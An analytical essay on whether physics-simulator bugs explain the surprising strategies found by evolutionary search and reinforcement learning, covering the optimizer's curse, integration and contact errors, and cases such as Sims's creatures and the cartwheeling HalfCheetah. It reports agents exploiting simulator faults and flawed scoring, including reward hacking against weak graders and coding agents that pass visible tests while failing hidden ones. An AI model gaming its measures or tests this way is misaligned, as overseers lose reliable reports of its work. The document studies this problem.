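# Simulator bugs as an explanation for surprising strategies in open-ended search

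## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Virtual creatures evolved in a physics simulator sometimes move by exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. In one experiment by Nick Cheney and colleagues, soft-bodied robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the simulator used coarse time steps for such small bodies to save computing time. Between steps, a robot's underside sank into the ground, and the force the simulator applied to push it back out made the robot vibrate across the floor.

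*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story among 32 anecdotes from people who work with evolving software. Similar stories circulate well outside that field, usually as evidence that a search process left to itself will do things nobody predicted. An obvious objection is that the creatures lived in a flawed simulator, and that search in a well-made one, or in the real world, would produce far fewer surprises.

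A simulator is a program that calculates, in small time steps, how bodies move, collide and fall. It normally stands in for a target system, such as a robot that someone means to build. Simulated physics often runs much faster than real time, so an experiment can get through many more generations than it could with real machines, and no hardware breaks. To tell good behaviour from bad, the designers write a measure, which is a formula that turns what a creature did into a number. Researchers call it a fitness function in evolutionary computing and a reward in reinforcement learning.

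Evolutionary search typically starts from a population of random designs. The program scores each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards most of the rest, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and the learning algorithm shifts its behaviour towards actions that tended to earn rewards. In both methods, the designers choose how to score behaviour but leave the program to find a strategy, which is why the result can surprise them.

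Designers of open-ended search try to build a system that keeps producing new behaviour, with no fixed end point, by letting agents compete or by rewarding novelty. A classic example is Tierra, a program by the biologist Thomas Ray in which pieces of self-copying code compete within a shared computer memory. Ray wrote one replicator by hand and set no goal beyond survival and copying. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

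By that standard, several of the most famous cases hardly qualify as open-ended. When Karl Sims evolved walking creatures in the 1990s, he used a fixed measure, scoring each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which two teams of simulated agents learned to build forts and break into them, also kept a single points system throughout, based on whether the seekers could see the hiders. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* nonetheless calls the game open-ended, which is true in a loose sense, since each team's progress created a new problem for the other.

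### What people have argued from the surprises

The surprises matter because people have built arguments on them. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a tension between creativity and control. They say that in ordinary directed search the designer specifies something close to what they want, whereas in open-ended search the designer specifies conditions that might produce it. The agents that emerge may then pursue goals that differ from both. Their main example is biological evolution, in which the only incentive was to survive and reproduce, yet which produced human intelligence and humans who use birth control to avoid reproducing.

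Ecoffet and his co-authors cite the anecdotes of Lehman and colleagues as examples of measures that search optimised in undesirable ways, and again when discussing the open question of how far anyone can steer a creative algorithm. They also cite cane toads, which people released in Australia to control a pest and which did great ecological damage without controlling it. On the other side, they cite foxes that breeders made tame in only 30 generations. They say that the evidence settles little. If every simulator story turned out to be worthless, they would lose only part of their case.

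Rohin Shah, summarising the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, doubted that open-ended search needed separate treatment. He expected its problems to differ from those of ordinary deep reinforcement learning in difficulty but not in kind. If he is right, it matters less that Sims and OpenAI used fixed measures, because the surprising strategies they found would bear on both kinds of search.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, make a stronger claim. They call open-ended AI "necessarily unpredictable", and they get there from a definition that they borrow from Hughes and colleagues (2024). Picture an observer who watches a system's output up to time t, then stops watching and tries to predict what comes later. In simplified notation, let L(t, s) be the observer's expected error about the item that the system produces at a later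 time s. The system shows novelty if, for every t and every later s, there is a still later time u such that

L(t, u) > L(t, s).

The first condition is that, however poorly the observer predicts the system's products, some later product will be even harder to predict. The second is that the system is learnable, meaning that watching longer improves the observer's predictions, so that L(s, u) < L(t, u) whenever t < s < u. A system that meets both conditions counts as open-ended. From the first condition, Sheth and colleagues conclude that people who start such a system will struggle to foresee whether its later products are safe.

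That derivation doesn't involve a simulator, so objections to simulators don't affect it. But it doesn't show that any existing system meets the definition for long, or that unpredictable output is harmful. A program that composed increasingly strange melodies could satisfy both inequalities. The first inequality also assumes an observer who has stopped watching, and the second implies that an observer who keeps watching will predict the output better.

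Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with traditional reinforcement learning, where, they say, the reward function helps people predict what an agent will do. Sims's experience fits this contrast poorly. He knew exactly what his formula rewarded, but he did not foresee that his first walkers would grow tall and rigid and pick up speed by toppling over. A designer who knows the measure can predict that the winner will score well, but not how it will do so.

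Some sources rely more heavily on the simulator stories. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses them to introduce specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective while missing its point. Its examples include simulated robots that "wiggled" up walls by exploiting a bug. The bug was in a video game's physics engine, so a reader would be wrong to take the example as a fact about robots.

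### The deflationary reading

That correction, made general, is the deflationary reading. Set out as an argument it runs:

1. The celebrated surprises depended on simulator errors.
2. The physical world, and software that is sound, contain no such errors.
3. So agents that learn or evolve there would surprise their designers far less.

It is hard to find a named author who defends the whole claim. It mostly appears as an objection that writers raise in order to answer it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, grant that simulator exploits may at first seem irrelevant to the real world, "where there are no simulator bugs", but reply that the deeper problem is the designers' mistaken assumptions.

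Nathan Lambert would accept the conclusion in part for robots and reject it for software. In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, he writes that the difference between simulation and reality thankfully prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour on robots. He reasons that motors and limbs respond orders of magnitude more slowly than electronics, which also slows the feedback between agent and world. This argument relies little on premise 1. He expects the opposite for software that handles people's email or bank accounts, because there the digital environment is the real one and feedback is almost immediate.

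Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* disputes that practice in a simulated world can take a system far beyond human ability when the simulation does not closely resemble reality. This is a different objection because it concerns how useful the results would be, and an agent can be surprising without being useful.

No one champions the claim, but it has some support from practitioners. In *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's account of the hide-and-seek work, Baker reports that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine. Lehman and colleagues observe that such exploits surprise people almost by definition, since the researcher usually doesn't know the bug is there.

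Premise 1 can be tested by counting, and the count could come out either way. Premise 2 is nearly a truism for the physical world, which cannot be an inaccurate model of itself. "Sound software" is a more demanding condition, because the program must have no fault that a search could reach. The conclusion also requires a third premise, that surprises seldom come from anywhere else. If designers are also surprised by their own measures, or by good solutions they had not thought of, then better physics removes only one source of surprise.

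### Surprise and error

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those expectations came from intuition, past experience or theory. They stress that surprise is subjective, so the same behaviour can surprise one person and not another. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that his team had not expected its seekers to "surf" around the arena on top of boxes. In the same article, Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, asked whether any of this should surprise people who had already watched AI systems invent strategies in the video games Dota and StarCraft.

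A program can surprise the person who wrote it, even though it is only a list of exact instructions, because for many programs the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. This is a well-known result in theoretical computer science. A designer can understand every line of a simulator and every term of a measure and still have no idea what ten thousand rounds of selection will produce.

Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once it has happened, and ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway. After someone has explained the time steps and the sinking undersides, the vibrating robot looks like something any careful programmer would have foreseen. The request seems fair, but the accounts come from the experimenters themselves, after the event, and someone who has told a story at conferences for years may remember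 being more surprised than they were.

A simulator error is any difference between a simulator and its target system that changes which behaviours succeed. It may be a numerical inaccuracy, a coding fault or a simplification that the designers chose deliberately. A simulator with no target system cannot have errors in this sense. Ground that lets a body sink in and then flings it out is an error if the simulator represents a laboratory floor, but it might be an intended feature of a cartoon platform game.

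Some programs, such as Tierra and the Atari game Q\*bert, don't model anything outside themselves. An evolved Q\*bert player found an unknown bug that let it score nearly a million points. That bug is a fault in the software but not a modeling error. Hide-and-seek is harder to classify, because box surfing counts as an error only if the arena represents a room with real boxes.

### Two questions to ask of each case

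Two questions are enough to sort most of the stories. The first, called the transfer test here, is whether the behaviour would still succeed if the simulator matched its target system. The second is whether the designer wanted the behaviour as it appeared in the setting where the search produced it. The answers combine in four ways.

| | What the designer wanted | Not what the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|
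| **Passes the transfer test** | Valid unexpected solution: wheeled robots reach a light by spinning towards it | Measure loophole: creatures bred for speed grow tall and fall over |
| **Fails the transfer test** | Reality gap: a gait walks well in simulation and slips on a real floor | Exploit of a simulator error: tiny soft robots vibrate across the ground |

The spinning robots were real machines with two wheels and two light sensors. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built them to see whether evolution would find a well-known steering scheme for driving towards a light. Many of the robots reached the light using other methods, and some drove to it backwards. No simulator was involved, so the robots' behavior passes the transfer test automatically. So does any behavior inside a program that has no target system.

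Sims's toppling creatures also pass this test. Real towers fall over too, and the top of a falling tower moves fast, so the strategy would still have worked in an exact physics engine. Sims had to change the scoring instead, giving each creature time to settle before its motion began to count.

The gait in the lower left cell is an invented example of a common problem. Ecoffet and colleagues thought that many near-term risks from open-ended search would arise this way, because search in the real world was too expensive and practical agents would have to train in simulation first. In such cases, the simulator error leads to surprising behavior in the physical world once someone switches the robot on. The deflationary reading therefore covers only agents that learn in the real system or in sound software.

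A perfect simulator would eliminate the cases in the bottom row of the table and leave those in the top row unchanged. The deflationary reading implies that most of the celebrated cases belong in the bottom row.

Neither question always has a clear answer. Most virtual creatures are never physically built, so the transfer test is usually a thought experiment about which feature of the simulated world the behaviour relied on and whether the target system has that feature. As for what the designer wanted, Krakovna and colleagues place desirable and undesirable novelties on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. The distinction depends partly on who is judging. A researcher who uses an Atari game to benchmark learning algorithms may be delighted when an agent exploits a loophole in the scoring, while someone who wanted the game played properly would call the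 same run a failure.

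## Why search finds a simulator's errors

A search program has no information about where its simulator is wrong. It finds the errors anyway, because it keeps whatever scores highest, and an error in a candidate's favour raises the score just as real ability does. For any one candidate,

simulated score = true score + error,

where the true score is what the candidate would earn in the target system. Anyone who picks the highest of many simulated scores is selecting partly for a high true score and partly for a large positive error.

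### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name taken from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's simplest example, an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero. The estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. An analyst who chooses that option and expects to receive its estimated value will therefore be disappointed by an average of 0.85. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

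Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. Call the chosen option C and the truly best option B. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, because the analyst chose C, and C's true value is no higher than B's. So

estimate(C) − true(C) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B).

B is the same option however the errors fall, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the left-hand side must average zero or more.

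The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation.

Selection acts on simulator errors that favour some candidates over others, such as one that helps only very small bodies. Errors that affect all candidates alike have less influence on which ones are selected. If simulated gravity is slightly too weak, for example, every robot jumps too high and the ranking hardly changes.

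The same argument applies to experiments outside a simulator. If an experimenter tested a hundred real robots once each, the highest score would probably be partly due to luck. A second run would reveal this, but rerunning a strategy in the same simulator will usually reproduce a simulator error exactly.

### The version for robot simulators

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Muratore, Gienger and Peters call the robotic form of the curse the simulation optimization bias. They consider an engineer who doesn't know a robot's exact masses, friction and delays. The engineer draws n plausible sets of values, builds a simulator from each, and trains on all of them. This technique is called domain randomization.

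A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected reward of a policy with settings θ in a simulator with physical values ξ, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average over the n simulators. The bias is

b = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0,

where E means the average over random draws of the physical values. The first term is the score of the best policy on the same simulators that the engineer used to choose it. The second is the best that any single policy could do across all the plausible simulators. On every draw, the policy chosen for those n simulators scores at least as well on them as the best all-round policy does, so the difference can't be negative.

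Nobody can compute the second term directly, because it requires infinitely many simulators. Muratore and his co-authors instead estimate the optimality gap, which is how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. They train a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then train a reference policy on each of several fresh sets, starting each time from a copy of the candidate. They subtract the candidate's score from the reference policy's on every fresh simulator, using the same starting positions and sensor noise for both. A large difference suggests that the candidate had adapted to quirks of its own training set.

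Training doesn't always find the best policy, so a reference policy sometimes scores worse than the candidate. The researchers then substitute a better reference policy if they have one, and otherwise count the difference as zero. They resample all the differences many times to get an upper confidence limit on the gap. If the limit is above a preset threshold, they start again with more simulators. The bias is the average amount by which the estimated gap exceeds the true gap, so they expect the bias to fall as the estimate does.

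One example of the bias involves a person in a catapult who may be on Mars or Venus and wants to set the spring for the lowest possible flight. With 30 random draws of the planet, the bias was about 0.91 metres, and it shrank steadily with more draws.

They also tested two real balancing machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball centred and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single simulator, built from the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, these policies failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Policies trained on varied simulators worked on the real machines in most cases.

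These failures are part of the reality gap, but people wouldn't recount them as examples of machine creativity. The method from Muratore and colleagues also covers only the errors that the engineer thought to vary. They acknowledge that it assumes the real system lies within the range of the simulators, which no one can guarantee. A collision routine that created energy from nothing would be in every simulator, so the estimate would miss it.

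### Small errors and rare faults

How much of a winner's score is error depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator adds independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the variance of the simulated scores is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and their standard deviation is about 1.12. The highest of 10,000 normal draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's simulated score averages 3.85 × 1.12, or about 4.3.

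True quality and error contribute to that score in proportion to their variances, so a fifth of it (0.25/1.25), or about 0.9, is error. The other 3.4 is real, which isn't far below the 3.85 that the truly best candidate would average. Search in such a simulator therefore mostly finds real quality. Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates as noisy and adjusting them towards prior expectations. Here that means multiplying every score by 0.8, which removes the average gap between the top candidate's score and its true quality.

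Now suppose instead that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a fault worth far more than any honest solution, and that these candidates have an average true score of zero. The chance that a search of N independent candidates meets the fault is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

The table shows both cases. In its last column, the fault exists alongside the small errors and wins whenever the search meets it.

| Candidates | Winner's score, small errors only | Real part | Error part | Chance of meeting the fault | Winner's average true score with the fault |
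|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

More search always helps when the simulator has only small errors, and the error stays at a fifth of the score. If the fault is also present, more search helps up to about 1,000 candidates and then ruins the result. A designer who checked the simulator with 100 random candidates would miss the fault 99 times out of 100.

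The chance that a search meets a simulator fault depends almost entirely on the length of the search multiplied by the fault's frequency. If better engineering makes the fault ten times rarer, a search ten times longer restores the old odds.

The fault must also add enough to a candidate's score for it to win. If it added only 2 points, an ordinary candidate that triggered it would score about 2 and lose to the best candidate that didn't use the fault, which scores 4.3.

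*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves more general results for a problem with the same structure, in which a program generates N answers with a language model and keeps the one that an imperfect scoring model rates highest. The proofs assume that true quality is bounded and that the scoring errors are independent of it. If the errors are normally distributed, the true quality of the chosen answer keeps rising towards the maximum as N grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme errors more often, true quality levels off. If they are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors more common still, true quality eventually falls back to the average for a randomly chosen answer.

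They also prove that if two scoring systems lead to the same true quality at every rank except the top fraction δ, the expected true quality of their picks can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the full range of quality. When δ is one in 10,000, 1 − (1 − δ)^N is the chance of meeting the fault in the example above.

When the errors are largest for the worst candidates, the top-scoring candidate can be worse than a random pick, even if the errors are normally distributed. Physics simulators may well have errors of this kind. In the soft-robot experiment by Cheney and colleagues, the time steps were coarsest for bodies with only a few cells, which were also unlikely to walk well.

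Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in real sets of answers and occurred only in code generation. But the public data they used had 32 answers per question, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would seldom appear in any one set.

Whether simulator bugs explain surprising strategies depends on how rare the bugs are and how much they raise a strategy's score. If most are small and evenly spread, search mostly finds strategies that score well on merit, and the surprises need some other explanation. If a simulator contains a few bugs that raise scores a lot, a long search will almost certainly end in a strategy that exploits one, and fixing them would remove that source of surprise.

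The table is only a rough guide because evolution doesn't draw independent candidates. Offspring resemble their parents, so 100,000 evolved candidates cover less of the search space than 100,000 independent ones. But if a weak form of a fault slightly raises fitness, selection can build on it over generations. Lehman and colleagues describe evolution as sometimes amplifying minor flaws in simulated physics, which a single round of random sampling could not do.

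### Rewards for novelty

A strategy that exploits a simulator fault must outscore every legitimate solution to win a search for the highest score, but when the designers reward novelty, it only has to produce new behaviour. Novelty search, the purest form of this approach, ignores any objective and favours candidates whose behaviour differs most from what it has already recorded.

Suppose a simulated floor has 100 squares, and a creature earns a reward for reaching a square that no earlier creature has reached. Once creatures have walked to all 100 squares, walking across the floor earns nothing more. A creature that slips through a badly modelled wall still earns a reward for each new square it reaches on the other side, whether or not it does anything useful there. Simulator errors therefore become the best remaining source of novelty as the legitimate options run out.

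For this reason, some game testers use novelty-seeking agents to find bugs. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares pure novelty search to the search for inputs that make a trained agent fail. Those faults are in the agent, not its simulator, but the same reasoning applies to simulator bugs.

Novelty rewards also limit how long a search exploits any one fault. The second creature to pass through a wall is less novel than the first, so the search moves on and may find many faults without concentrating on any. Whether a fault is rewarded also depends on how the designers describe behaviour. If they record only where a creature ends up, one that vibrates impossibly but stops in an ordinary place does not count as new.

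A novelty reward raises the share of faults among the surprises, then, but it favours valid unexpected solutions for exactly the same reason.

### Measurements of exploitation against search effort

Researchers have recently begun to measure, mostly with language models, how exploitation changes with the amount of search. The errors they study are in the measure or the checker, so their results bear on the general mechanism and only indirectly on physics simulators.

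*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, the number of samples at which the expected true reward stops rising. In the example with the rare fault, that number is about 1,000. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that picking the top scorer eventually backfires on some datasets but not on others, which fits the idea that the distribution of errors determines whether it backfires.

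In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote 30 pieces of software, guided by tests they could see and run. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, and measured exploitation as the difference between the two pass rates. If the difference came only from unfinished work, it should shrink as the agents keep revising, but it persisted for all three agents, and the largest differences often grew.

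The pattern was uneven, though, because the typical difference stayed fairly flat when the search strategy always kept the best version so far. The measure is also imprecise, since a genuine attempt at a working program whose parts don't fit together produces the same kind of difference as a program built to satisfy the visible tests.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clearer trend from training on medical tasks. A weak grader gave credit for meeting items on a checklist, and a separate panel of judges reviewed the same answers. At the first checkpoint, the panel rejected about 39% of the items that had newly earned credit. That share rose by about 25 percentage points over training, with similar rises for models of three sizes. In the example with small normal errors, by contrast, the share of error stays constant. The rise suggests that training was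 running out of real improvements to find, but not of grader mistakes to exploit.

### The cheetah that broke its simulator

Comparable curves for physics simulators are hard to find. The nearest case comes from *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021). The study tested whether automatic tuning could beat human experts at choosing the settings of an algorithm called PETS, and wasn't looking for exploits. PETS learns to predict its environment and uses those predictions to plan its actions.

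One test environment was HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged running figure in the MuJoCo physics engine, with a reward for forward speed. The experiment nested one search inside another. PETS searched for good actions, while a tuning method searched for PETS settings that would improve its performance. The simplest tuning method tried 40 random combinations of settings for 300 trials each, a total of 12,000 trials of 1,000 time steps. Another, population-based training, repeatedly replaced the worst agents in a group with altered copies of the best.

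Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled instead of running, which built up far more speed than running allowed. The best settings produced about ten times the return of the experts' settings. In one set of runs with population-based training, the top five agents averaged around 50,000 points. Some agents went so fast that the simulator stopped with an overflow error, which occurs when a number grows too large for the program to represent.

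Nathan Lambert, a co-author, recounts in Interconnects that the case went onto DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples. He attributes such exploits to over-optimisation in a simulator or tool with "weird features". The popular account that the agents broke MuJoCo is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish the cartwheel from the unlimited speed. The cartwheel might pass the transfer test, since real objects roll too. It would then be a measure loophole, because a reward for forward speed doesn't require the agent to stay on its feet. Unlimited speed would fail the test, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a bug in the environment. HalfCheetah doesn't represent any particular robot, so nobody can build one to check.

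Better tuning clearly led to stranger behaviour here, though the experiment didn't separate the effect of the amount of search from that of the kind of search. The kind of search did affect which behaviours emerged. One variant of population-based training restored earlier, better-performing agents when newer ones did badly. When the researchers used it to tune the planning settings, it produced reliable fast runners but never the cartwheel. Agents had to stumble and fall before they could learn to roll, and this variant replaced the ones that fell.

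## Physics-engine errors that evolved creatures exploited

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates motion. It moves time forward in small steps, often hundreds for each simulated second. At each step, it adds up the forces on every body, such as gravity, drag and the pull of muscles, and works out the body's new velocity and position. Then it checks whether any bodies overlap and pushes apart those that do.

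A physics engine advances time in discrete steps and pushes bodies apart when they overlap. Both are approximations of real physics, and either can give a body energy that its muscles didn't supply. A creature scored on speed or height benefits from that energy as much as from moving well.

### Time steps and twitching swimmers

When Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in the early 1990s, his physics engine at first used the simple Euler method to advance time. Lehman and colleagues report that this method worked well for ordinary motion, but errors could build up when body parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

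A weight on a frictionless spring shows why twitching paid. Let x be its position, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, so that its acceleration is −ω²x. The Euler method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during a step of length h, which gives

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x.

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). After substituting the new values and multiplying out, the terms containing xv cancel, leaving

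new E = ½(v² + ω²x²)(1 + ω²h²) = (1 + (ωh)²) E.

A frictionless spring should keep the same energy, but one simulated with Euler's method gains energy at every step, wherever it is in its swing. On a graph of ωx against v, the true motion is a circle, and each Euler step moves along a tangent, so it always lands slightly outside the circle.

The table gives the energy after one simulated second as a multiple of the starting energy.

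| Angular frequency | Step of 0.01 s | Step of 0.005 s | Step of 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rad/s (1.6 swings a second) | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 rad/s (3.2 swings a second) | 51 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 50 rad/s (8 swings a second) | 4.9 billion | 180,000 | 12 |

The energy gained therefore ranges from very little for a slow paddling stroke to an enormous amount for a fast twitch. Sims's creatures can't have come close to the largest figures, because water drag constantly removed energy and muscles drove the limbs. The spring is only a model of the exploit, but it may be a fairly close one, since Sims's published design used restoring springs to keep joints within their limits. A small part rattling against such a limit is a weight on a spring, and lighter parts vibrate at higher frequencies.

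The usual cure is semi-implicit integration, which changes one detail. The engine calculates the new velocity first and then uses it, instead of the old one, to update the position:

new x = x + h(new v).

The quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv now stays exactly constant. The true energy still fluctuates, but it cannot keep growing as long as ωh is below 2. At 50 rad/s with a step of 0.01 seconds, the highest energy is at most 1.67 times the lowest. The method takes no more arithmetic than the original, but it fails when ωh exceeds 2, so very stiff springs still need short steps.

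Sims's published system used a more elaborate method, Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg, which calculates each step in two ways, treats the difference as an estimate of the error, and shortens the step when that estimate is too large.

### Contact and free energy

Many engines separate overlapping bodies with a penalty force, which acts like a stiff spring between them. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) gives the basic version, in which the force is the stiffness k times the overlap depth d, and zero when the bodies don't overlap. This spring stores energy of ½kd².

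A real ball pays for that energy by slowing down as it presses into the floor. A simulated ball can be just above the floor at one step and a distance vh below it at the next, without any force having acted in between. It keeps all its speed and also has up to ½kv²h² of stored energy, which the penalty force then returns as upward motion. Compared with the ball's original kinetic energy of ½mv², the free energy is at most

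kh²/m = (ωh)²,

where ω² = k/m. This is the same factor as in the Euler calculation.

Suppose a 100-gram body hits the floor at 1 metre per second, with a contact stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a time step of 0.01 seconds. The body can sink 1 centimetre before any force acts on it, which gives it 0.05 joules of spurious energy, as much as its kinetic energy on impact. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, it can sink only 1 millimetre and gains at most 1% of its impact energy.

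Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved vibrating soft robots that lengthened the simulator's time step by having fewer cells. The simulator used longer time steps for small bodies because it treated them as more stable. Doubling the time step could give a body up to four times as much free energy from each impact.

Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, which removes energy from each bounce. They also raised the minimum body size and changed the time-step calculation so that bodies sank less into the ground. They did not change the fitness measure, which already rewarded what they wanted.

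Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different contact error. According to Lehman and colleagues, they struck the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Corners are difficult for collision code because two touching corners have no single obvious direction in which to separate. In some of Sims's other runs, creatures moved by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs, exploiting a mistake in how the simulator conserved momentum. In real physics, the forces on the paddle and the body are equal and opposite, so a creature cannot drive itself forwards by hitting itself.

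In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims lists a video of "bloopers", outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating. By 1994 he had concluded from such cases that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors.

### Coding faults

Shorter time steps and better contact forces don't fix programming mistakes. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the equipment that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but he had near-perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

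He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics. The program calculated the force on the hook as a number with a maximum size, and anything larger rolled over to zero, like an old car's mileage counter. A controller that braked violently enough could register no force. The scoring favored low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot, so a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart got a perfect score.

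In NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train evolving robots, players put up walls so that their robots will learn to go around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine NERO runs on. Like the Q\*bert bug, this was a software fault and not a modelling error, since NERO doesn't represent any real robot.

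Rerunning the same behaviour with a much shorter time step helps to separate numerical errors from coding faults. The energy from an Euler twitch or a coarse ground contact should shrink towards zero, but Feldt's overflow would probably remain because the error lay in how the simulator stored the force.

### After the repairs

Fixing these faults removed the exploits, as it should if the bugs explained the surprising strategies. NERO's robots went back to walking around the walls, as the developers had expected.

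After Sims patched the physics, his creatures evolved many other interesting ways of moving that broke no physical laws, according to Lehman and colleagues. Some swimmers paddled with symmetrical flippers, and others had long jointed bodies that wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures inched along like caterpillars, some walked on the corners of their blocks, and some waved a limb in the air to rock the whole body forwards. Sims thought some of these strategies would have been difficult for a designer to invent.

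With the physics errors fixed, the same search still produced movements that nobody had designed. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, that the surprises largely disappear once the physics is sound. Better physics also wouldn't have stopped the tall creatures from scoring well by falling over.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Nobody physically built the later creatures, so the judgement that they obeyed physical law rests on watching and analysing simulations. The repaired engine also kept some deliberate simplifications, such as letting connected parts pass partly through each other and modelling water as drag on moving surfaces without simulating the water's own motion. And an interesting gait isn't necessarily surprising, especially to someone who set out to evolve gaits.

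Replications make it less likely that the later gaits depended on an undiscovered bug. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe several groups that reproduced Sims's results on ordinary PCs, and report their own version, built on an off-the-shelf physics engine. They also point out deficiencies in such engines. But different programs are unlikely to share the same coding mistake, so a kind of movement that evolves in several of them probably doesn't depend on a bug.

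### Contact errors in current robot simulators

Most robot simulators still advance time in fixed steps. Kurtz and Castro list MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, Genesis, Drake, Bullet and RaiSim among them, and trace the approach to computer graphics and games, where speed matters more than accuracy. Engineers who design cars and aircraft mostly use software that adjusts its steps to keep the error small, as Sims's did. Robotics researchers have avoided adjustable steps because stiff contacts force the steps to become tiny, and training a robot in simulation requires enormous numbers of steps. Kurtz and Castro's integrator, CENIC, adjusts its steps, and they report that it runs about as fast as the fixed-step simulators.

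In MuJoCo and Drake, a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface, at a height that grows with its speed. This error comes from a simplification that makes the contact equations easier to solve, and Kurtz and Castro note that it doesn't vanish as the time step shrinks. A behaviour that relied on it could therefore pass the shorter-step check and still fail on a real floor.

How far two simulated bodies sink into each other is also partly a matter of choice. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, explains that in engines with springy contacts, the depth depends on the chosen stiffness. Only two of the engines in the survey have a paper that reports a depth. The word "penetration" does not appear in the paper on Isaac Gym, the simulator used by 35 of the 113 methods.

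Readers can no longer infer much about a simulator's contact errors from its name. Newton, a recent engine, offers several solvers that handle contact differently. One is a version of MuJoCo's solver, and Isaac Lab can run either that or Nvidia's PhysX engine.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, compared Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton with motion-capture recordings of real objects, including bouncing balls, swinging weights, cloth and foam. They gave each engine the objects' measured physical properties and left the other settings at their defaults. No engine was accurate in every test. The largest errors were in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of solid soft objects. The impact errors are relevant here because Sims's jumpers and Cheney's robots both got their free energy from contact.

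*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a contact error. It covers RoboTwin 2.0, a PhysX-based set of simulated tasks for testing robot-control models. In one run, a model called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flew out. The 10-gram can gained about 2.4 joules while the robot was not touching it.

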